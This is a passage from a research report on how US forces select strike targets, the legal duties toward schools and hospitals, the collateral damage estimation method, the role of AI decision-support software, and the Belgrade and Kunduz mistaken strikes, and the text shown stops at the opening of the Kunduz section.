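# Human judgement and algorithmic target recommendations in military strikes, and the protection of schools, hospitals and other civilian sites

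## How a target is chosen and what the law requires

Targeting is how an armed force selects the places, people and equipment it may attack, ranks them, and matches a weapon or other means to each. In a large modern force, most of this is office work. Analysts compile files on possible targets, specialists choose weapons, lawyers advise, and a commander approves a list. Software has stored those files and calculated weapon effects for many years. Newer systems built on artificial intelligence (AI) also search intelligence data and propose targets. International humanitarian law, which the US military calls the law of war, places the attacker's duties on the people who plan and approve a strike, whatever software they use.

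A strike can harm a school or hospital in two ways. Military staff may mistake the building for a military site and aim at it, or they may aim at a real military site and harm the school or hospital because it is nearby.

### The six phases of the US targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US targeting doctrine for all the services, describes a cycle of six phases. Officers still learn the same six, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). The phases can overlap, and staff run them at two speeds. In deliberate targeting, they plan strikes on known targets in advance; for air attacks, planners work on guidance for operations at least 72 hours away. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually the present 24 hours.

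The cycle begins with the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation. The commander sets objectives and priorities, specifies which actions against targets are allowed, and decides whether anyone else may validate targets or approve the final list.

A building becomes a target in the second phase, target development. Intelligence analysts and targeting officers ("targeteers" in US usage) study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. For each candidate they open an electronic target folder, which holds images, intelligence, planning data and legal notes. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate by checking again what the place is and what it does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military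 use, reasoning that the agencies could not vet everything. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when US forces may use force. Air, land and naval commands nominate targets from the validated lists, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list.

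Schools, hospitals, religious sites, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list, which under the doctrine is explicitly not a target list. So a ranked list of targets never contains a school under its own name. If analysts have mistaken a school for a barracks, it appears in the ranking as a barracks. A reviewer learns of a school beside a target only if someone has entered it on the no-strike list or noted it in the target's folder.

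During the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists called weaponeers work out which weapons would have the desired effect. Certified staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians nearby. A high estimate can send the decision up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft ranked list of targets. The list may hold more targets than the available forces can strike, so planners mark a cut line. They then assign aircraft, ships or other forces and issue orders.

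Units plan and carry out the missions in phase five. Planners are supposed to confirm then that the target is where the folder places it and that striking it still serves the objective. In the last phase, combat assessment, analysts judge the strike's effects, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. For dynamic targets, the whole sequence shrinks to six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that staff may know less about such a target before they strike it.

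Military lawyers, called staff judge advocates, have no phase of their own. Under the doctrine they must be immediately available, and commanders should consult them at every level during planning and execution. Their role is to advise the commander, who makes the decision. Their advice depends on the facts they are given. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the US missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, points out that a lawyer who reviews a target on the basis of an outdated classification will not discover that the classification is wrong.

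The Joint Targeting School's staff course lasts ten days, with about 64 hours of teaching. It includes one hour on the law of war and one on collateral damage estimation, and no listed lesson is about AI or automation. The law and estimation lessons are introductions, and specialists train elsewhere, but they suggest that a typical graduate relies on others for legal advice and collateral damage estimates.

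### Where software enters

A decision-support system is software that processes data and proposes targets or plans for a person to accept or reject. It does not fire weapons. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* gives three examples of its output: a possible target, the collateral damage expected from an attack, and a suggested course of action. These outputs belong mainly to phases two to four of the US targeting cycle.

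Targeting automation is older than current AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed it as "decision support technology". Staff used it to search for targets, model how damage to one system (such as an electricity grid) would affect another (such as fuel production), pair weapons with targets, and send approved target lists to the forces that would carry out the strikes. A central intelligence database held the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders, and was continuously copied across hundreds of network nodes. This gives every headquarters the same record, so a wrong entry can reach all of them.

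The Joint Chiefs described a similar danger with weather forecasts. They warned that if forecasts pass from machine to machine, users may not know the weaknesses of the data or whether a specialist has reviewed it, and may take risks based on expired information. The record of a building's use can also become outdated, though more slowly and with less to draw attention to the change. The same appendix cautions staff against relying on automation for targeting expertise.

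Software now acts earlier in the targeting process than it used to. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023 and concluded that they are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, the core tasks of phase two. Dorsey and Bo therefore dispute the common view that decision support is a harmless aid that leaves human decisions unchanged. If software determines which candidates an analyst sees, it has shaped the decision before any human review begins.

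Unlike software that recommends targets, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks them without a further human decision once someone has activated it. Policy debate concentrated on these weapons for years and only more recently turned to software that advises. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute for research on peace and conflict, compared the two kinds of system by their character, risk of unintended harm, legal position and policy responses. The distinction between them depends on human review, in which a person examines each recommendation and can reject it. The distinction weakens when people approve almost everything they see. One reason they might do so is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) identifies this bias and the opacity of machine-learning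 systems as ways in which decision support can degrade the judgement it is meant to assist.

### The legal tests in order

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rules in the most detail. It had 175 states parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Its rules therefore bind those three states only where the same rules are also part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

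A planner must first ask whether the object is a military objective. Under Article 52(2), an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's status can therefore change. One example the Joint Chiefs of Staff give is a school, which can become a military objective if enemy troops take up position in it and may stop being one if they leave. The US reads the test broadly, to include objects that help an enemy sustain a war as well as fight it, but acknowledges in its doctrine that the treaty definition does not contain these words.

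Hospitals have further protection because attackers must respect them as medical facilities. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it for hostile acts that go beyond self-protection, and even then the attacker must give a warning before striking.

Article 52(3) requires an attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that a place that normally serves civilians, such as a house, a place of worship or a school, is not contributing to military action. Article 50(1) likewise requires the attacker to presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

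The precautions in Article 57 begin with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

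Proportionality is the last test and applies to targets that have passed the others. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no formula for "excessive". Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that the attacker has to exhaust the precautions, including constant care, before and during the proportionality assessment. A commander who could have avoided most of the harm by striking at night cannot defend a daytime strike by arguing that the harm was smaller than the advantage.

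Article 58 also requires the defending side to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Under Article 51(8), one side's breach does not release the other from its own obligations. If a navy builds a depot against a school wall, it may be at fault, but the attacker must still take the expected harm to the children into account.

### Which rules bind the United States, and what "good faith" adds

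For most of these tests, it makes little practical difference whether the treaty itself binds a state. Just Security treats Articles 52(2) and 57 as customary law that binds the United States, and US doctrine reproduces the Article 52(2) definition almost word for word. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also list proportionality as a fundamental principle of the law of war and state it in terms very close to the treaty's.

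The presumption of civilian use has been the contested rule. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained this presumption. Its lawyers argued that the rule would require more certainty than is possible in war and would encourage defenders to mix military sites with civilian ones. Academics and members of Congress objected, and in July 2023 the department reversed its position. Caroline Krass, then its General Counsel, described the new position in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* as a legal duty to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective.

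The revised text ties this duty to good faith. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note on the revision, a commander must honestly and genuinely believe that the target is a military objective. There is no fixed standard of proof, and what is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to the commander's own forces and the expected advantage. Speculation is not enough, so a man is not a target merely because he is of military age. But a commander who has judged the available information in good faith and taken feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt".

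Some critics thought the revision went too far, and others thought it changed too little. An article in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series objected that the revision turned a cautious practice into a legal requirement. It cited a 2022 US Army legal handbook under which commanders applied one good-faith test to all targets, with no presumption for civilian objects. Before the revision, Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Richard Durbin had complained that the manual used the phrase "feasible precautions" instead of the treaty's "all feasible precautions". The revision kept the manual's wording.

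This dispute matters less than it seems to when a database wrongly lists a school as a military building. The treaty presumption applies only when there is doubt, and a wrong label stated with confidence creates none. The US version presumes protection in every case, but available information can override that presumption, and the wrong label counts as such information. Under either version, the school's safety depends on somebody checking the label, so verification is the most important of the tests in such a case.

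The 2023 manual's examples of feasible precautions include reviewing the reliability of the supporting intelligence, comparing target locations with no-strike lists, rechecking approved targets at reasonable intervals, and gathering fresh images. It also says that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". The difficulty is whether an attacker may count time pressure that it created itself. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. That seems right at least for fixed sites in a planned campaign, where the only deadline is the attacker's own. It is harder to apply to a mobile missile launcher that is about to fire.

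### A depot with a school next door

A hypothetical example shows how the tests work together. A navy stores munitions in a depot of five buildings on the coast. A sixth building, just outside the depot's fence, used to be a workshop and is now a school with 200 pupils. The depot is a military objective, but the school is not.

Suppose the target database still lists the sixth building as a workshop, although it is now a school. Software that ranks targets from this database proposes all six buildings. A search of the no-strike list finds nothing, because nobody has added the school. The collateral damage estimate covers people around the target but omits the pupils, because the building is recorded as a workshop. The lawyer reads a folder about a naval workshop, and the commander expects a real military advantage and almost no civilian harm, so he or she approves the strike. Several people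 have reviewed it by then, all relying on the same database entry.

Striking a school in the belief that it is a military building is a failure of distinction, because the weapon is aimed at a civilian object. It is also a failure of verification if a feasible check would have revealed the school. The proportionality test offers no protection, because it weighs the expected harm on a false premise. Just Security argues that an officer who believed the building in Minab was an empty military facility could have found the civilian risk minimal, so the question is whether that belief rested on adequate precautions. A higher commander must approve a strike when expected civilian deaths exceed a casualty threshold. Lowering that threshold would not have saved the pupils, because the expected number of deaths was close to zero, but a recent photograph of the playground might have.

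Now suppose that the record is correct and the school is on the no-strike list. Planners aim at the five depot buildings and know that blast and fragments may reach the sixth. They can choose a smaller weapon, a different angle of attack or an hour when the classrooms are empty, or they can strike another depot of similar value that has no school beside it. If some risk to the pupils remains, the commander has to decide whether it is excessive. Staff may still underestimate the blast or get the school's timetable wrong, or the commander may overvalue the munitions. A better label would not correct these mistakes, because everybody involved already knows that the building is a school. Software can help with the estimate, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out leaving the decision to a purely "mechanistic or numeric process".

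The two situations can also occur together. If sailors from the depot move their command post into the school, the school may become a military objective while they use it. Pupils still inside remain civilians, and their expected deaths count in the proportionality assessment.

In all of these cases, the legal question is what a reasonable commander would have foreseen with the information reasonably available at the time, because Article 51(5)(b) refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" military advantage. An attack that killed ten pupils could still have been lawful if they died because a missile's guidance failed in a way that nobody could have predicted. A commander who expected to kill a hundred pupils for a trivial military gain acted unlawfully even if the school turned out to be closed that day. The number of dead is a reason to investigate and can be evidence of what planners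 should have foreseen, but it does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning excuses an attacker who has mistaken a school for a target. In Just Security's analysis, distinction is an objective duty, so a strike aimed at what is in fact a civilian building violates it on its face. An honest but negligent belief may reduce or remove the attacker's blame, but it does not make the strike lawful. The US position is that a reasonable view, held in good faith, satisfies the duty. The two positions are closer if a view counts as reasonable only when the attacker has checked it. In Just Security's analysis, failure to take feasible steps to verify a target is a separate breach of Article 57, whatever the attacker sincerely believed. Whether anyone has committed a crime depends on stricter tests of intent and knowledge.

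## How the US military estimates harm to civilians near a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon has released to the public, contains the US rules for both the no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, commands have since moved to a later, classified edition, so some details may have changed. The Pentagon has confirmed that it made one large change in 2018, when it dropped the casualty thresholds used to refer some strikes to a higher commander.

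### How a site gets on the no-strike list

Each regional US command keeps a no-strike list for the countries in its area. Staff first search the central intelligence database, where every facility has a code for its function, such as secondary school, hospital or mosque, and collect every facility with a protected code. Other government departments, allies and outside parties can propose additions, by telephone or e-mail if necessary. Analysts check the code and location of each proposed site, and the Defense Intelligence Agency looks for errors such as one place entered under two names. If a site seems to be at risk, the command may list it before anyone has verified it.

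Schools, hospitals, religious sites, refugee camps and dams belong to Category I, the more sensitive of two groups. Category II covers homes, markets and most public utilities. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), also included any building of unknown function in Category II. The 2015 categories do not list such buildings, but analysts must still count every building near a target unless it is clearly uninhabitable.

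Before an attack, staff must compare the target with the latest no-strike list. This check cannot detect a school miscoded as a workshop, because the list comes largely from the same database as the target's record. Small towns are probably most at risk from such errors, because analysts look for protected sites first around places already on a target list. If there is no target list, they start with the national capital and work down by city size.

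Analysts must presume that a school or clinic inside a military base is genuine unless they confirm otherwise, and must give it a separate record. The base then goes on the target list, and the school or clinic goes on the no-strike list. The two records may share an identification number, in which case only the function code, a suffix and usually the name distinguish them.

### How a site loses protection

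When the enemy uses a protected site for military purposes, the regional commander, or someone the commander designates, uses current intelligence to decide whether the site has lost its protection. If it has, analysts add a second, "hostile" function code to the site's record, note the date and the reason, and move the site to the target list. Troops under fire from a building do not have to wait for this process, and neither does a commander who has confirmed the military use and has little time to strike. A site that serves soldiers and civilians at once becomes a "dual-use" target, and the civilians inside still count in the estimate.

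In the 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that protected buildings in general could lose their protection only if the adversary had been notified, but in the 2015 edition they applied the duty to warn specifically to hospitals.

The rules for restoring protection are weaker. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend, but do not require, periodic reviews of a site that has become a target. After 12 months with no sign of a return to civilian use, commands should arrange for analysts to delete the site's protected record and leave only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep reviewing the site after that, and a school that reopens later depends on this review for its safety.

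Images used for an estimate should be less than 90 days old, or less than 180 days old if nothing suggests that the area has changed. According to a footnote, this limit does not set how often analysts must update the database. A strike can therefore be based on a photograph from last month and a ten-year-old label in the database. The photograph may show a playground, but this helps only if the person studying it is still checking what the building is.

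### The five levels of the estimate

Before any attack, the method requires answers to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them? If not, how many casualties are likely? Is the harm excessive compared with the expected advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

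Analysts work through these questions in up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for protected sites inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, they move to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon make the hazard area smaller.

The first hazard area is large enough to cover the effects of all but a few conventional weapons in the US inventory. At levels two and three, analysts narrow the choice to guided weapons and then to particular warheads and fuses. At level four, they generally assume a fuse that sets off the bomb inside the target or underground, so that the structure or the ground contains most of the fragments. The construction of neighbouring buildings matters at this level, because people indoors are more likely to die from a collapse than from fragments, and weak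 buildings collapse at a greater distance from the blast.

A low estimate still allows for some risk. At the first three levels, the hazard area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. At level four, it ends where a building would suffer less than 1 per cent structural damage.

If protected sites remain inside the smallest hazard area, analysts go to level five and count people. For each building they calculate:

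expected casualties = (floor area affected in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table that gives typical densities for each kind of building in that country by day, by night and during special events. Analysts can replace the table's figure if they have better information, such as drone footage of people coming and going. For most guided weapons, the casualty factor for an indoor site is 1 if the inner half of the hazard area reaches the building and 0.25 if only the outer half does. Analysts add up the estimates for all the buildings and round up to a whole number. The result does not separate deaths from injuries, although officials often speak of deaths when they discuss the thresholds.

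The commander then compares the total with the casualty threshold, officially the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". If the total is at or below the threshold only at certain hours, the strike counts as low with a restriction such as "night attack only". If it is above the threshold at every hour, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it.

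### A school partly inside the hazard area

Suppose a school next to a depot has 20,000 square feet of floor and 200 pupils, or 10 people per 1,000 square feet. The hazard area covers 60 per cent of the floor, or 12,000 square feet, and only the outer half of the hazard area reaches the building. The estimate for school hours is then 12 × 10 × 0.25 = 30 pupils killed or injured, which is 15 per cent of the total. At night the school is empty, so the estimate is zero.

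With a threshold of 10, the local commander could approve the strike only at night. With a threshold of 30, the commander could also approve it at noon, because the estimate of 30 would not exceed the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the commander could still approve a night strike, unless a caretaker sleeps in the building. The caretaker would add 0.15 to the estimate, which would be rounded up to 1, so a higher level of command would have to decide at any hour.

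The threshold determines only who decides whether to strike. The legal duty to wait for dark when waiting has few drawbacks applies even if a strike at noon would be within the threshold.

If the database instead lists the school as a barracks, the analyst does not treat it as a protected site and assumes the people inside are soldiers. Although the arithmetic is still correct, the estimate falls from 30 to zero at every hour, and the restriction to night attacks no longer applies.

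Other errors are less serious. If the density table were wrong by a factor of two, the estimate would be 15 or 60, and the commander would still know from either figure that there are children next to the target. The false label removes that information, and no later step in the calculation can restore it. Positive identification is the first step of the method, but the analyst making the estimate only confirms that somebody else has done it. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, an error that the estimate assumes has already been ruled out.

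### What the number leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge many of the method's limits. They warn staff never to present a level-five estimate as a precise casualty count. The method assumes that weapons work as designed, and it ignores pedestrians, passing cars and anyone else whose presence analysts cannot predict. It requires no estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres. Analysts must search their images for protected sites that are missing from the no-strike list, but in those images a clinic on the second floor of an apartment block looks like an apartment.

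The method also leaves out secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off fuel or munitions at the target. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had stopped video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

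The estimate also leaves out most harm that occurs later or further away. The formula counts people in places that the weapon physically reaches. Specialists add casualties from toxic clouds or burst dams, but the worksheet has no line for a patient who dies because a strike cut the electricity to a hospital several streets away. It also has no line for families who lose clean water or sick people who lose their only clinic. Power lines that serve civilians are on the list of protected objects, but if a strike is likely to damage one and threatens nothing else, the estimate is still "low".

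Many strikes never get the full analysis. In "dynamic" strikes, which are aimed at targets that appear suddenly, a ground controller or aircrew may make a spoken "field" estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded version of the method. A senior official said in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) that the vast majority of strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria were dynamic.

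The accuracy of the estimates is also unclear. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that his team relied on old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and that the military never compares the number of deaths it anticipated with the number that occurred. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it is generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool because so many things influence civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual damage do differ. Comparing a forecast with its outcome is much simpler than working out how many lives a piece of software saved, which is hard, as the spokesman says. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether an estimate of 30 deaths usually means 10 or 90.

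### How thresholds varied between campaigns

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the threshold to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. That day a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians, though Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. Gersten told Defense Daily that with an agreed number, a commander could answer the lawyers' objections and go ahead.

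The numbers that followed come mostly from current and former officers speaking to journalists, often anonymously.

| Campaign | Reported threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, from 2007 | up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Islamic State, first phase | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Islamic State, from late 2015 | up to 10 in several areas | Military Times |

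An official inquiry described in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* found that a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, had breached a limit written as "NCV = 0", which confirms that the limit was zero. Defense Daily says this limit was loosened at the end of 2016, but Military Times had already reported the change in April of that year.

Thresholds also varied within a campaign. The threshold for a strike on Osama bin Laden was 30, according to Gersten, while for a low-ranking commander it was typically zero. In Iraq and Syria, permission to risk killing ten civilians might cover one city block for a few hours. A retired officer told Military Times that the figure depended on the target's strategic value and on how sensitive the local population was to foreign troops. These thresholds were matters of policy. The legal rule against excessive harm was the same in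 Iraq and Afghanistan, but a strike expected to kill 12 civilians needed higher approval in Afghanistan in 2010 and did not for some targets in Iraq in 2007.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it had abandoned the thresholds because it found them neither effective nor useful. It has not said publicly what now requires a decision from a more senior official. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, based on interviews with current and former national security staff, that the Trump administration has lowered the rank at which officers may authorise lethal force.

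### Whether numbers displace judgement or discipline it

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, treats the casualty threshold as part of a long trend of armed forces turning legal and moral judgements into numbers. Decision-support systems may strengthen the trend because they produce more numbers, faster. Dorsey accepts that such software can also help to protect civilians, but worries that commanders will stop asking whether the harm is excessive and ask only whether the figure is under the limit. Dorsey also points to anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgements. A commander used to working with a limit of ten may come to see nine deaths as normal and look less hard for a way to avoid them.

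The wording of the US method gives this worry some support. Its fifth basic question covers both whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeat only the second part when they describe the level-five calculation. This could be defended on the grounds that no worksheet can show that harm is excessive, and that the Joint Chiefs elsewhere tell commanders to weigh the estimate with many other factors. But a busy officer who reaches the end of the worksheet has a precise answer about who decides and only a general reminder about the harder question of whether the harm is excessive. Gersten's account of the threshold's origin also supports the worry, because he describes it as a way to end an argument with the lawyers.

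Some advocates of civilian protection nevertheless wanted to keep the thresholds. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without a threshold, nothing forces commanders to discuss which civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, argued that officers who fight from the air are remote from the people below and need a check. He said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the threshold is low. The article gives no figures, and low thresholds may have coincided with less intense fighting.

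Estimates have stopped some attacks. According to a retired officer in Military Times, commanders identified seven Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa soon after the bombing of Syria began in 2014, but left them standing because civilians were too close. David Deptula, a retired general, objects that a limit of zero expected civilian casualties goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, which gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. That is a serious objection if the limit bans strikes outright, but a weaker one if commanders can exceed it with a superior's approval and the superior answers quickly.

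How superiors answer requests for authority matters as much as the number. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians. Austin told him to do what he thought best, "100 times out of 100". Gersten meant this as praise for Austin's trust in his officers' judgement, but his account also suggests that the extra review rarely changed the result, at least for urgent strikes.

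The reply to Dorsey is therefore strongest for low limits, because with a limit of zero or one, a senior officer has to consider almost every strike that is likely to harm civilians. With a limit of 30, a senior officer has to consider only the worst cases, and there Dorsey's criticism seems right. Abolishing the limit does not settle the matter, since commanders can be careless without one.

### The 2022 programme and its reduction

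In 2022 the Pentagon launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which addressed several gaps in the older method. According to Allam, it called for planners to map where civilians are in real time and to analyse the risks to them in more depth before an attack. A current map might show that a supposed barracks is a school, which is more valuable than the density table's estimate of how many people a typical school holds. The programme's main institution, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, opened in 2023 and gave basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies and other departments.

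The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and expected to be fully operational by the end of that year. By then it had nine staff, seven of them civilians, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Two defence officials confirmed in July 2026 that the number had not changed. Allam's March 2026 article describes the programme as ended, but Turse's account suggests that a remnant survives with little influence. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon forced him out, told Turse that officials keep it mainly so that they can say they are following the law. Bryant has reason to be bitter, but other officials told Turse that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents, including the strike on the school in Minab.

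Current and former officials, some of whom had helped to build the programme, told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Nobody can test that claim, because the Pentagon cut the programme before it was fully in place.

According to the report that Turse obtained, the centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Faster work has some value for an office of nine, but analysts would need records of past harm to compare estimates with results, as Lewis and Garlasco had urged. Those records would also be the natural way to test the accuracy of the assistant's assessments.

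## Mistaken strikes chosen by people: Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

US forces hit an embassy in 1999, a hospital in 2015 and an aid worker's car in 2021 because people had mistaken each for a military target. In all three cases the weapons hit what the crews aimed at. The official accounts mention no software that proposed the target, so the strikes show how targeting can fail when people choose the targets.

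### Belgrade, 1999

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies.

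Pickering, a US under secretary of state, gave the Chinese government the official explanation of the bombing (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). A month later, Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained the error to Congress (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). The two accounts agree on almost everything.

The CIA had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but bombs of this kind need coordinates. An intelligence officer checked three maps, none of which marked the directorate, and estimated its position from the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti, assuming that house numbers on both streets followed the same sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of these assumptions were wrong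 in New Belgrade. Soldiers use this technique to find a rough position in the field, but Tenet told Congress that nobody should use it to aim bombs.

From then on, reviewers treated the estimate as fact. The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The file contained no warning that the location was uncertain, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They concentrated on the directorate's military value, the method of attack and the risk to neighbouring buildings. According to Pickering, staff also trusted the procedure because it had produced so many correct locations before. The CIA had little practice at nominating targets. The Independent reported that this was the only one the agency nominated in the conflict, and Tenet said the agency had no written procedures for officers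 to follow.

Reviewers compared the coordinates in the file with those that an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in a database. Tenet called this check circular, because it could not show whether the coordinates belonged to the right building. Reviewers also searched databases for protected sites near the target. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that included it still gave the old address, some four miles away. The "no-hit" list, as the no-strike list was then called, contained the same mistake because its compilers had not built it independently of the target databases. Satellite images showed an office building without flags or seals. The collateral damage assessment therefore found nothing sensitive in the area.

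The Chinese embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list. US officials had visited the new building, and some CIA and Pentagon employees knew where it was. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the address, but nobody copied it into a database because the report was about something else. Pickering and Tenet both explained that reviewers did not ask about the embassy because it was not their target. That is true, but the reviewers could have asked someone familiar with the city what stood at the target coordinates, and the answer would probably have stopped the strike.

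Tenet blamed the outdated records on the intelligence agencies' priorities. The agencies built their databases to catalogue targets, and when resources were short, they often cut database maintenance first. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that Tenet had warned about the state of the databases in a secret document two months before the bombing.

One intelligence officer doubted the location. He had no part in the targeting and had learned of the nomination by chance, but he remembered information he had seen a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he called an officer at the task force in Naples, said he thought the location was wrong and promised to try to resolve the matter. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for two days of training.

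When he returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, he found the building on that night's list. He could not reach his contact in Naples, and another officer there told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters, but the officers in Europe recalled understanding that it was still a legitimate directorate target. His doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack. He did not suspect that the building was an embassy. If he had, his call would have been much harder to misunderstand.

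According to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, the CIA fired one officer after an investigation. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident, and The Independent described state television's 15-minute rebuttal of Pickering's briefing. In October 1999 two newspapers, The Observer and Politiken, published a joint investigation that concluded the attack was deliberate. If they were right, the bombing was not a mistaken strike and does not belong among these cases. The official account comes from the agencies at fault, but it does not rest only on their word, because the House intelligence committee separately interviewed the officers on both ends of the telephone calls and reviewed the original targeting documents. Its chairman, Porter Goss, said that the calls appeared to be a case of simple miscommunication and that nobody involved had believed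 the target was the embassy.

### Kunduz, 2015

The hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, was on the no-strike list under its correct coordinates. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the coordinates to several US officials. The crew that attacked the hospital did not have ready access to the list, according to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

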